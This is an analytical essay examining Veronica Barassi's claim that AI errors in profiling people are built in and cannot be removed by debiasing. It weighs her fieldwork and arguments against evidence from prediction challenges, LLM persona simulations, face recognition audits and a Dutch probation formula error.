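# Veronica Barassi's argument that AI errors in reading people are built in and cannot be fixed as bias

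## What does Barassi claim, and what research led her to it?

In May 2021 the anthropologist Veronica Barassi argued that AI systems will always be inaccurate and biased when they profile people. Her essay, *The Human Error of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the Italian online magazine Agenda Digitale. She believes that engineers have a duty to reduce the bias but cannot remove it, and that societies will therefore have to learn to live with the errors.

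Barassi is a professor of media and communications at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. She earned her doctorate in social anthropology at Goldsmiths, University of London, and taught there until 2020, according to her St. Gallen staff profile, *Veronica Barassi*. Her earlier research was on social media and political campaigning, and she wrote *Activism on the Web* (2015), according to Loughborough University's biography page, *Professor Veronica Barassi*.

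Algorithmic profiling uses data about a person to infer what they are like or what they will do, often to decide something about them. Barassi recounts an everyday case in *Tech Companies Are Profiling Us From Before Birth*, an excerpt from her 2020 book. On holiday, three weeks into her second pregnancy, she asked Google whether she could use a hot tub and whether flying raised the risk of miscarriage. She found most of the answers on BabyCenter, a website for parents. Each search left a data trace, a record that companies could store, combine with others and analyse. Barassi calls this turning of everyday life into data "datafication". Advertisers then inferred, correctly in this case, that she was pregnant and began to profile her before she had told her mother.

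### The fieldwork with families

Barassi became interested in children's data in 2015, when she realised how much of it companies were collecting. Her three-year research project in London and Los Angeles led to the book *Child | Data | Citizen* (2020). The project's website, also called Child | Data | Citizen, describes the final design. Barassi held fifty in-depth interviews with parents, a count of interviews rather than families. She also followed what eight families posted about their children on social media for eight months, and documented the datafication of her own family for two years. Only these eight families and her own came close to being observed over time. In addition, she studied the privacy policies, business models and patent applications behind four social media platforms, ten health-tracking apps, four home hubs (smart speakers and similar devices) and four educational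 platforms.

She found the parents through Facebook groups, baby clubs, parks, libraries and word of mouth. She looked for variety, and the parents included cleaners, lawyers, gay parents, divorced parents and single mothers who had adopted. In *Data Injustice and Ethnographic Sampling?* (2019), a post on the project's site, she explains that she treated none of them as representative of a class or an ethnic group, because she does not believe that ethnographers can make representative claims about society. The interviews can therefore show how a misleading record comes about in a particular home, but not how common such records are.

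In the homes she visited, Barassi repeatedly found that people did not use technologies the way designers expected. One of her cases in *The Child as Datafied Citizen* (2018) is Pia, a mother in Los Angeles who shared a baby app with her partner so that both could follow the baby's feeding and sleep. The app became "too much work", and their entries were messy and inaccurate. If a company later analysed the log, its results would reflect the parents' patience with the app as well as the baby's sleep.

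Barassi reports in the 2021 essay that other families tried to confuse the companies that tracked them, some by "self-censoring" and some by "playing with the algorithm". A decoy search leaves the same kind of trace as a sincere one, and the data doesn't record why the person made it.

In the essay, Barassi draws most on a 2018 interview in Los Angeles with a parent she calls Cara, who described internet advertising companies as "parasites" and "gossipers". Cara said that when people infer something about you from a single piece of information and get it wrong, "it feels like gossip", and an advert prompted by a Google search had given Cara that feeling. Barassi thinks the comparison describes how profiling works as well as how it feels, because data technologies also build an approximate picture of someone from fragments. She returned to the feeling in her later work on family life with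 *Algorithmic violence in everyday life and the role of media anthropology* (2022), a study of how profiling leaves people belittled and objectified.

None of these methods compared a company's profile with the person it described. Barassi asked parents to imagine what stories other people could build from their children's data, and she found that one child's traces could support several contradictory stories. The same child might be cast as a type of consumer, a health case, or a member of a class or a political camp. This is good evidence that profilers are likely to make mistakes, but it does not measure how often they do. The British Academy, which funded the research, nevertheless listed "biased and inaccurate algorithmic predictions" among the main findings in its case study, *Critical questions about "dystopian futures" being built into data protection laws*. Barassi had been more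 careful in a 2018 keynote lecture, *Child | Data | Citizen*, where she asked what kind of knowledge anyone could produce from such inaccurate traces and replied that "so far we don't know the answer".

In September 2018, Barassi sent a report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, co-signed by Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International. Her accounts of it show a similar shift. The report covered what she called home life data, the family, household and highly contextual information that voice assistants and smart appliances collect. A child who asks a parent's smart speaker for a song adds to a record that the company may file under the parent. When she announced the report in *Home Life Data and Children's Privacy* (2018), Barassi stressed privacy. She wrote that nobody knew what algorithms were doing with this "messy" data, and she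 asked the regulator to review its effect on children. In the 2021 essay, she stated the report's conclusion more firmly, writing that profiling people from such traces would "inevitably" produce a reductionist and inaccurate analysis of their behaviour. By reductionist she means that it treats a few measured features as enough to explain a person.

### From household bills to decisions about rights

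Barassi is concerned that the data companies use to guess which pram someone wants, where a mistake does little harm, now also feeds much more serious decisions. She holds that no boundary remains between consumer data, which companies collect to sell things, and citizen data, which institutions use to decide what a person may have or do. Her example in the 2021 essay is CLEAR, a database that the information company Thomson Reuters sells to investigators. In February 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that the American immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had access to it. CLEAR held more than 400 million names, addresses and user records from customers of more than eighty companies that supplied water, gas, electricity, telephone, internet and cable television. These customers did not know they were supplying data for investigations. Barassi found on the database's website that it was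 also used in cases of tax fraud, healthcare fraud and money laundering, and in decisions about child custody.

CLEAR shows data moving from one purpose to another, but it does not by itself show that the data is wrong, and an address on a gas bill is usually correct. In her 2018 keynote, Barassi gave a better example of how such a move can create an error, taken from a 2014 US Federal Trade Commission report on data brokers, the firms that buy and sell personal data. A broker might place someone in a group labelled "Biker Enthusiasts". If a motorcycle dealer buys the list and sends that person a coupon, it matters little whether the label is accurate. An insurer who buys the same list may conclude that the person takes risks, a judgement nobody had in mind when the broker made the label.

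Families can rarely avoid this data collection. At an indoor play area in Los Angeles in 2017, an employee asked Barassi for her children's names and dates of birth, her home address, her phone number and her email. When she asked to opt out, the employee said she could do so only by not buying a ticket. Other parents described the same pressure from schools, banks and doctors. In her book, Barassi adds that this pressure fell unevenly. Mariana, a Mexican cleaner in Los Angeles, had managed without email or a smartphone until 2017, when she had to go online because her children's school moved homework and messages to a digital platform. Barassi calls people in this position datafied citizens. Others use data to build stories about them and judge them by those stories, whatever they would have said about themselves.

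### The Human Error Project

Barassi concluded from her work with families that a company could track a child from before birth, combine records from home, school and clinic, and still not have an accurate, explainable or fair profile. She writes in the Human Error Project's *The Datafied Citizen and AI Error* that this persuaded her to study the failures of profiling directly. She launched the project at St. Gallen in 2020. Its name plays on the sales argument that AI avoids human error. In her view, companies and public bodies that adopt AI for this reason get systems full of errors that humans put there.

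The project's aims concern people's responses to AI errors more than the errors themselves. In the Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions*, the team describes a plan for a hundred in-depth interviews in Europe, alongside studies of journalists, civil society organisations and critical technology entrepreneurs. The researchers chose Europe because most earlier work dealt with American inequalities. They use "the human error of AI" as an umbrella term with three parts:

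- **Bias.** Humans make AI systems, so the values and beliefs of those humans and their societies will always shape the results. This is much wider than the usual technical sense, in which a system is biased if, say, it makes more mistakes about one group than about another.
- **Inaccuracy.** The data comes from everyday practices that are messy, contradictory and out of context, so predictions contain partial truths and misrepresentations.
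- **Unaccountability.** Often nobody can explain or verify a prediction, and the person concerned then has no good way to challenge it.

Unaccountability differs from the rest of the group because a prediction can be correct and still be impossible to explain. Opacity is therefore not a kind of mistake, but it matters because it allows mistakes to go uncorrected. For example, someone an insurer has labeled a risk-taker cannot correct the label without knowing it exists.

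Barassi has since extended her account to generative AI in *Toward a theory of AI errors* (2024). In September 2026, she began a four-year study of how AI persuades and influences families with teenagers in Switzerland, Germany, France and Italy, according to the University of St. Gallen's *PersuasiveAI Futures*.

### Three claims in one

Barassi usually presents her position as a single thought, but it contains three claims, and each needs its own support:

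1. No system is free of its makers' culture.
2. Data traces lose the context and intention that anyone would need to understand a person.
3. No technical correction can therefore make profiling trustworthy.

Barassi's claim about culture comes from anthropology. Anthropologists have long accepted that they interpret other people's lives through their own beliefs, which they can reflect on but never set aside. Barassi applies the same reasoning to software. In her 2019 talk *What tech companies know about your kids*, she describes an algorithm as a set of rules that people in a particular culture designed for a particular result, so it cannot be objective. This is hard to deny, but it applies to every system that people make. In the same talk she praises AI for predicting the course of a disease and for helping to fight climate change, and the designers of those systems have a culture too.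 Something other than culture must therefore explain why AI would be acceptable for those uses but not for judging people.

Barassi's claim about context is meant to explain why reading people differs from detecting a tumour. People search for things on a friend's behalf, lie to apps and, as she says in the talk, "think one thing and say the opposite". Pia's log and the decoy searches are evidence of this, but they support only the fairly modest claim that a profile may be inaccurate. Barassi made a similarly modest claim in 2018, when she wrote that the patterns companies find in children's data are "not necessarily accurate". That is much weaker than claiming that a profile cannot be accurate. Her own pregnancy searches fall between the two claims, since advertisers were right about the pregnancy but knew nothing of what it meant to her. Her argument therefore depends largely on whether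 "inaccurate" means a false conclusion about someone or a shallow understanding of them, and she moves between these senses without saying so.

Barassi's third claim, made in her 2021 essay, is that we cannot trust these technologies to read humans. She rejects the industry's promise to correct its algorithms with fairer data because, in her view, every database reflects the society that produced it. Even if both her premises are true, she would still have to show that the errors of profiling are too large, or too hard to contest, for the decision at hand, since lenders and courts never have a complete understanding of anyone. The answer could well be different for offering someone a coupon than for deciding a custody case.

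She also states the conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the 2019 talk, she said profiling technologies are "always" biased and "never really" accurate, and in the 2021 essay she wrote that they will always be both biased and inaccurate. In an interview for Response-ability.tech's *Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she said of biased systems that there is "no way to fix them", but immediately added that people can limit the bias. According to the Human Error Project's statement of aims, which cites work from 2022 and so is not an early version of the idea, AI systems "often (if not always)" fail in some way when they read humans. The difference matters to regulators, who have reason to test each system and ban the bad ones if profiling fails often but not always. If it always fails, a good test result is no reason to trust a system, and regulators can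 only decide where to forbid profiling and how to limit the damage elsewhere.

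## Why would turning a life into data produce errors?

Barassi's explanation can be divided into three steps, which she discusses in different places. A data trace loses the context of the act that left it. Systems then sort the trace into categories that belong to a particular culture. Some of those categories rest on measures that scientists dispute. Separating the steps is useful because better data would remove some of the resulting errors but not others.

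### Traces without context

In the 2021 essay, Barassi writes that the data in digital profiles is often "stripped from the feelings, thoughts and context that produced it". People search, buy and post for many reasons, and a system with only a record of what they did must guess why.

Suppose that 1,000 people search for the symptoms of depression, 300 of them for themselves. The others might be worried about a partner or writing an essay. A company that labels all 1,000 as worried about their own mental health is wrong about 700. It then adds a second signal, such as late-night use of a meditation app, and labels only the 200 people who show it, 120 of whom were searching for themselves. The number of wrong labels falls from 700 to 80, and the share of correct labels rises from 30% to 60%.

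More data has clearly helped, though the shorter list also misses 180 of the 300 people who were searching for themselves. The remaining errors are harder to remove. The company can't separate the 80 people on the list who were not searching for themselves from the 120 who were, because it has recorded two things each person did but not why they did them. A third signal might split the group further. Barassi's argument holds only if some errors would remain however many such signals the company added.

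Whether the 80 errors matter depends on what the list is used for. Every model leaves things out, and an omission is an error only if the model's purpose requires the missing information. A search engine can show a helpline number to all 1,000 people, regardless of their reasons, without harming the 700. An insurer that raises premiums for the 200 charges 80 of them more because of a partner's illness or a homework assignment. The loss of context therefore makes a profile unfit for decisions that depend on motive or circumstance. This is a narrower conclusion than Barassi's claim that profiles are always inaccurate.

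### Categories from one culture

Barassi discusses how people teach systems to classify in an article for the London School of Economics' media blog. Her first example comes from *Atlas of AI* by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. Crawford describes how the concept "human body" splits into "male body", "female body", "adult body", "young body" and so on. Barassi agrees with her that such divisions are political as well as cultural, since they reflect the inequalities of the society that produced them. A system that uses these categories cannot correctly classify someone who fits neither "male" nor "female", even from a good photograph.

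Her other example is the Melanesian "dividual", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern described in 1988 as a person made up of relationships with others rather than a self-contained individual. Barassi doubts that anyone will train machines to understand such a concept. Profiling usually assumes that each record belongs to one separate person. That assumption can also fail in a London home where a whole family talks to one smart speaker.

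Barassi also blames "binary data systems" for reducing human experience, but the binary format doesn't seem to be the cause. A computer can store a diary in ones and zeros without losing a word. The reduction happens when someone decides which boxes a form will have. A category also doesn't have to be universal to be useful. Bankruptcy is a legal invention that differs between countries, yet a lender may predict fairly well who will go bankrupt under the local law. The risk of error is greater when a company applies a category to people who live by other distinctions.

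### Measures that scientists dispute

In February 2021 CNN reported that schools in Hong Kong were using software called 4 Little Trees to work out children's emotions from their faces. In *Nature*, Crawford traced this system and most others like it to the psychologist Paul Ekman. According to Ekman, six emotions (fear, anger, joy, sadness, disgust and surprise) are innate, exist in every culture and show on the face.

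Barassi cites a 2014 study in which Maria Gendron and colleagues compared Americans with members of the Himba, a people of southern Africa. By Barassi's account, they concluded that earlier research on universal emotions had used the wrong methods. She also cites Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that the relationship between expressions and emotions was still an open question, partly because a face often doesn't express a single emotion. Barassi adds the work of anthropologists who hold that culture shapes emotions themselves.

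She writes at one point that this research has "discredited" the six emotions and at another that their universality is "yet to be proven". Her argument needs only the weaker claim. Software may recognise a scowl every time and still be wrong that the child is angry, since children also scowl when they concentrate. If the people who prepare the training data label every scowl "angry", more photographs will only make the system repeat the mistake more consistently. In *Oops?*, an introduction to a collection on technological errors, Ananny and Hudson (2025) cite a 2022 paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli, who concluded that emotion detection from still images "crumbles into inconsistency". Crawford attributes Ekman's popularity to how well his theory suits what AI systems can do, because companies can easily standardise and automate six tidy emotions.

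Barassi applies the same argument to measures of the body and the mind. Many wellness programmes rely on body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Citing Sabrina Strings's *Fearing the Black Body* (2019), Barassi says that the index's makers modelled it only on white bodies and did not study healthy weight across populations. For IQ tests, she relies on Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), which criticises the measurement of intelligence, from skulls to test scores, for using the white man as its reference point.

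A measure's bad history is a reason to check it, but doesn't show how well it works now. Body mass index could still predict diabetes in people its makers ignored, or it could fail badly, and we could only find out by studying those people. If the thresholds were wrong for them, doctors could set new ones. That would be much easier than repairing emotion recognition, because the face may not reveal the feeling at all.

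Barassi and Patra (2022), in *AI Errors in Health?*, apply the argument to medical AI, which they say relies on measures with "a long history of scientific bias". Their own evidence comes from 520 European news articles about AI errors. They found that coverage of health usually treated errors as problems for technology to solve and rarely mentioned the science behind the measures. These findings describe news coverage and don't show how often medical systems fail.

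### The theory of errors

Barassi's 2024 article places these problems within a more general theory of errors, a philosophical account of what a mistaken judgement is and how it arises. She argues that computer scientists treat AI failure as something they can predict and learn from, while she sees it as "a complex social reality" shaped by data, design, inequality, commerce and political conflict. She traces the failures to "erroneous knowledge production", mischaracterisations and "flawed cognitive relations". On this view, the mistake begins in how a system reaches a judgement about the world, before anyone sees a wrong output.

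Rahi Patra, a doctoral researcher on the project, says in *Reporting AI Errors?* that the team wanted such a theory because neither AI safety researchers nor critics of biased technology had one, although some of the critics wrote about "glitches". The team combined anthropology with philosophy, "especially Indian Philosophy".

Indian philosophers have argued about error for centuries. A standard example is someone who mistakes a rope for a snake, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' project description, *Theories of Error in Medieval Indian Philosophy*. Maṇḍana Miśra (c. 660–720) wrote the first comprehensive overview of the competing explanations. Profiling can go wrong in a similar way. The rope is real and so are snakes, but the judgement that connects them is mistaken. Likewise, the person did search for symptoms and some people are depressed, but the company is wrong to conclude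 that this person is. The comparison also suggests a remedy. Someone who fetches a lamp will see the rope, and a company could ask the people on its list whether the label is right.

Barassi also applies the theory to generative AI. She and her colleague Philip Di Salvo wrote *The Failed Epistemologies of AI?* (2024), a call for papers for the Annals of the Fondazione Luigi Einaudi. It groups chatbots that "hallucinate", or invent facts, with predictive policing systems that lead to wrongful arrests. Some cases connect the two, such as one Ananny and Hudson mention, in which an AI system mistook a crime reporter for a criminal. The reporter's name appeared alongside crimes because he had written about trials, but the system lost that context.

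Other hallucinations have little to do with reading people. When a chatbot invents a book title, it hasn't reduced anyone's life to a category, and the title can be checked in a library catalogue. Invented titles and profiling errors are both failures of knowledge, but we can't tell from that how often either one happens. For profiling, we can only find out by comparing predictions with the people they describe.

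### How predictable is a life?

The best-known attempt of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. 160 teams used a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes at about the time the child was fifteen, including school grades, eviction and job loss. They had 12,942 survey responses, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The usual score, R², is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best score for grades was 0.19, using 2,121 children as training data. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because the events differed in frequency (23% for job training and 6% for eviction).

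To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction.

The case of one girl, Hennessey, fits Barassi's argument almost exactly. At nine, she answered a question about closeness to her mother with the lowest option, "not very close". Her mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house, but the questionnaire recorded this the same way as a merely cool relationship. The algorithm predicted an average grade of 2.71 on a scale from 1 to 4, and she reported 1.25.

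Charles attended an online school and did well except in the one term the study measured, when he worked in the basement and played video games. His grade that term was 1.75, while the prediction was 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. The prediction arguably described Charles better than the official record did.

Bella's grades fell after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. This happened after the last survey the teams could use, and someone who knew her well at nine would not have foreseen it either, so datafication did not cause this error. A good part of the unpredictability of lives probably comes from unforeseeable events like these, which limit human judges as much as algorithms.

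Lundberg and colleagues also give a precise way to separate the errors that a better algorithm can remove from those it can't. Let Y be the outcome, X everything on record about a person and f(X) the prediction. Then:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the average squared error. Var(Y | X) measures how much outcomes vary among people with the same record, and its average is the "irreducible error". The final term, "learning error", measures how far the prediction is from the true average for people with that record.

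In the example of people searching for symptoms of depression, each person counts as 1 if they were searching for themselves and 0 if not. With only the search on record, the best prediction is 0.3 for everybody, and the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With the second signal, the best predictions are 0.6 for the 200 people who show it and 0.225 for the other 800, and the error drops to 0.1875. "Irreducible" therefore means that no algorithm can lower the error without more information about each person.

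Squared error drops by only 11%, an R² of about 0.11, even though the share of correct labels doubled. Likewise, a score of 0.19 can be good enough for deciding which schools should get extra tutors but far too weak for deciding what to expect of one child.

Collecting more facts about everyone tends to increase learning error as it reduces irreducible error. If each of the 12,942 responses were a yes or no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, many more than the people who have ever lived. A system would hardly ever find two people alike to learn from.

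A British study, Wolfram's *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), counts against Barassi's argument. It used data on people born in one week of 1958, who at eleven had written essays of about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Transcripts of 10,511 essays survive. Wolfram used a language model to turn each into 1,536 numbers and added hundreds of measures of vocabulary, style and spelling. Together, the essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data predicted cognitive ability with an R² of 0.7, close to the consistency of the tests themselves, and explained 38% of the differences in how far people eventually got in education. A model built on ordinary survey data did about as poorly as those in the Fragile Families Challenge.

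This is reductionism in Barassi's sense, and it worked much better than her argument would suggest. Even so, it left 62% of the differences in education unexplained. The strong result was also for predicting scores on the kind of test that Gould criticised, and predicting those scores very well doesn't establish whether the test measures intelligence.

### Simulating a particular person

Language models allow a more direct test. Researchers give a model information about someone, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's real ones. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the largest gains in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since updated their work with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their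 lives and views. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers withheld the answers the model had to predict, on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
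| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Age, race, gender and similar details were almost worthless for predicting a person's answers, which strongly supports Barassi's attack on categories. A simulation built on demographics matched the real person's answers 61% of the time and those of a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time. But the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and people's own consistency, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI can never read people accurately. People also contradicted themselves on a fifth of the questions (last row of the table), so no profile could match both sets of answers.

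An earlier version of this research became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a percentage of the participants' own consistency, not of all answers. Calculated the same way, the 72.8% would be about 92%.

Much of the detail in the interviews was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With bullet-point summaries, it was 68.7%. But the evidence on summaries is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites a dataset of 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions, in which summaries of people predicted less well than their full records.

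The simulations did worse when the participants had to act. In five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, using the interviews did not improve the predictions. No version without special training predicted a person's choices better than the sample's average choice did. This resembles Barassi's remark that people think one thing and say another, since what participants said about themselves did not reveal what they would do with money.

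Results from the Netherlands are also less impressive. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used 500 Dutch people's earlier survey answers to predict their later ones. With no personal information, a model matched 47.8% of the answers on regular topics such as health, work and politics. The best simulation, which also drew on relevant past answers, reached 53.6%. The simulations were least accurate on subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers, the people a reductionist profile would be most likely to misrepresent.

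Park's participants were paid to tell an interviewer about their lives for two hours. Companies mostly work with data people leave behind, and results from that kind of data are closer to Barassi's view. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a sixty-question personality test as those people. Neither the posts nor longer selections of them consistently improved the answers. For people with very high or low scores, the models often gave answers near the middle. When the researchers supplied the true personality scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 could turn them into fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests it had more trouble reading the person from the posts than filling out the test. All four models are old by now, and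 a current one might get more out of the same posts.

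## Why does she say debiasing cannot solve the problem, and is she right?

Debiasing means changing a system's data, training or outputs to reduce unfair differences between groups. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with software trained on the firm's past hiring. The firm mostly hired men, so the software ranks women too low. Developers could add records of women who did the job well, or give more weight to the few they have. They could change the training to penalise making more mistakes about women than about men. They could also lower the passing score for women without changing the software, although some countries' employment laws forbid this.

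In her 2021 essay, Barassi gives three reasons why fairer data will not fix biased algorithms. Databases reflect an unfair society, bias has other sources too, and the people making the corrections have biases of their own.

### Records of an unfair society

Her main evidence is *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), in which Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford studied predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. They examined thirteen American jurisdictions that had used or developed such systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racist or otherwise unlawful policing. If officers plant evidence or stop people because of their race, the resulting arrests enter the records like any others.

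Barassi writes that systems in several jurisdictions "relied on" this dirty data, but the study's evidence was more mixed. The researchers concluded that such data had gone directly into Chicago's system. They saw a very high risk that the same had happened in New Orleans, and in Maricopa County, Arizona, the authorities had disclosed too little to tell.

Cleaning the records would only partly help, because an auditor can delete a fraudulent arrest but can't add offences that no officer saw. Suppose 100 drug offences take place in each of two districts, but police patrol one much more heavily and record 40 offences there and 10 in the other. All 50 records could be true, and software trained on them would still forecast four times as much drug crime in the first district. If the police respond with more patrols there, next year's records will be even more lopsided. The best part of Barassi's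 case against "clean" data is that records can mislead even when they contain no false entry to correct.

Her Italian example raises a different problem. She cites a 2019 Wired Italia investigation, which found that foreign citizens made up 80% of the entries in the database behind Sari, the Italian police's face recognition system, though they are less than a tenth of Italy's population. Even if the software made mistakes equally often with every face, about four in five false matches would point to a foreigner. Debiasing the software would not change that, but the police could change whom they keep in the database.

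### Sources of bias other than data

Barassi takes three types of bias from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Pre-existing bias comes from the designers or their society. Technical bias comes from limited tools and resources, and her example is emotion recognition. Emergent bias appears only after a system is built, when society changes or people use the system in a setting its designers did not anticipate. Testing before launch cannot rule out emergent bias, so a system that is fair on release may become unfair later.

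Barassi concludes that "there is no such thing as a computer system that is not biased", but Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper does not support this. Its definition, quoted in Atomic Object's *Bias in Computer Systems, and Beyond*, covers only systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate". A payroll program can reflect its makers' culture without unfairly discriminating against anyone. Friedman and Nissenbaum also wanted people to judge systems by their freedom from bias, as well as by their reliability and accuracy. Barassi's claim is true in her wider sense of bias, but a system can be biased in that sense without treating anyone unfairly.

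She also cites a more cautious paper, Gangadharan and Niklas's *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019). They argue that technical changes are not sufficient to prevent discrimination, partly because people disagree about what fairness is and partly because much discrimination involves no computer. They interviewed 30 representatives of European civil society organisations, and had to broaden their questions because people in the pilot interviews did not understand or identify with the term "algorithmic discrimination". Many of the organisations saw technology as one of several ways the same groups lose out. For example, a fair tenant-screening score is little use to someone if the landlord still refuses to show them the flat. This is a reason to take other measures as well as debiasing, rather than instead of it.

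Barassi recommends that developers examine themselves as anthropologists do, because nobody can set their own culture aside. However, her essay cites many scholars who corrected biased work. Gendron and colleagues found faults in the methods of earlier research on emotions, and Gould found them in the measurement of intelligence. These critics had a culture too, but they could still identify particular mistakes. Self-examination might prompt a developer to look for such mistakes, but it can't show where they are. A developer who admits to a Western outlook still won't know whether the software works in Nairobi until someone tests it there.

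### What coexisting with error requires

Barassi seems to contradict herself about whether developers should try to remove bias. She writes that "we have the responsibility to reduce that bias", but also that the industry's strategies to combat it "completely miss the point". She then recommends finding ways to coexist with AI's errors "rather than trying to fix" them.

Barassi is best read as objecting to the promise that bias can be eliminated, not to the work of reducing it. She complains that the industry's strategies spread the belief that algorithms "can be unbiased". Hospitals similarly can't promise to eliminate infections, but hygiene saves lives, and staff watch patients closely because they know it will sometimes fail. This reading also fits Barassi's demand that systems used by courts and police be "studied, tested, evaluated and sometimes prohibited", which would make little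 sense if every system were equally bad.

She is not very specific about what coexisting with error would involve. She argues that developers should reduce bias where they can, reflect on their own assumptions and stop claiming objectivity, and that public agencies should test systems and sometimes do without them. She welcomed the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to treat profiling by police, schools and employers as high-risk and to ban practices such as social scoring, though she expected it to be hard to implement.

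She says least about people who have been profiled. Her concern with unaccountability implies that they need an explanation they can check and challenge, but she sets out no appeal procedure and doesn't say who should be liable for a mistake. For someone whose insurer has wrongly marked them as a risk-taker, those details matter more than whether the insurer admits that its software can be wrong.

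One reason for the gap is that The Human Error Project set out to study how people coexist with AI's errors, not to recommend how they should. At its closing conference in June 2024, described in the project's *When machines fail us*, Barassi said of these technologies that "we cannot rely on them" and that how developers deal with their fallibility is an exciting question. The remedies came from other speakers. The journalist Luca Zorloni wanted a legal duty to disclose algorithms with a significant public impact, and Ilia Siatitsa of Privacy International wanted developers to design for the most vulnerable people first.

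### Face recognition has improved, but unevenly

Even if no system is neutral, some are much fairer than others, and companies can make them fairer. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries to test three commercial systems that labelled faces as male or female. The systems mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

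Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, IBM's from 34.7% to 17%, and the Chinese company Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%. Amazon, which the original audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

These are large improvements within about a year, and they count against the idea that correcting bias misses the point. But the new versions still sorted everyone into male or female, so Barassi's objection to such categories still applies.

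Face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, has a longer record. In 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, found that most algorithms had different error rates for different groups. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that more varied training data can help.

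The gaps have not disappeared. For *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, NIST set each algorithm to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then compared different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. False match rates still varied by age, sex or race, even with excellent photographs. Verihubs, an identity verification company, cites an extreme case from an earlier NIST report. At a setting that produced one false match in 25,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 35 to 50, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about one in 35, roughly 700 times as high.

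Better algorithms also help only if customers install them. In slides with results up to 2026, Grother, who works on NIST's tests, reports "broad durable gains" at one American developer but warns that customers may keep using old versions. The gains were in false rejections, where software fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. This kind of error might keep a traveller waiting at a passport gate, whereas a false match can lead to an arrest.

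Barassi opens her essay with such an arrest. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, a Black man, in January 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better algorithm would have made the bad match less likely, but a detective could have prevented the arrest anyway by comparing her with the footage. Checks like this are probably the most useful form that coexisting with error could take.

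### Some errors are plain defects

OXREC is a formula the Dutch probation service adopted in 2018 to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the software had used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round, ever since the service introduced it. The inspectorate also found that the software contained the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571.

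The inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through two versions of OXREC, the one the service used and the one its developers had intended. The service's version gave the wrong risk category for about 21% of combinations when predicting any new offence and 6% when predicting a violent one. For any new offence, the category was too low about twice as often as too high. These percentages count rare combinations as much as common ones, so the share of real cases with the wrong category could be higher or lower.

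Swapped formulas have nothing to do with the complexity of human life, and a programmer can correct them. It is more worrying that the mistake went unnoticed for seven years. During that time, probation staff heard on an internal podcast that without OXREC their judgement was no better than tossing a coin. Although Barassi's explanation of AI errors does not fit this case, her warning about misplaced faith in the objectivity of technology applies well.

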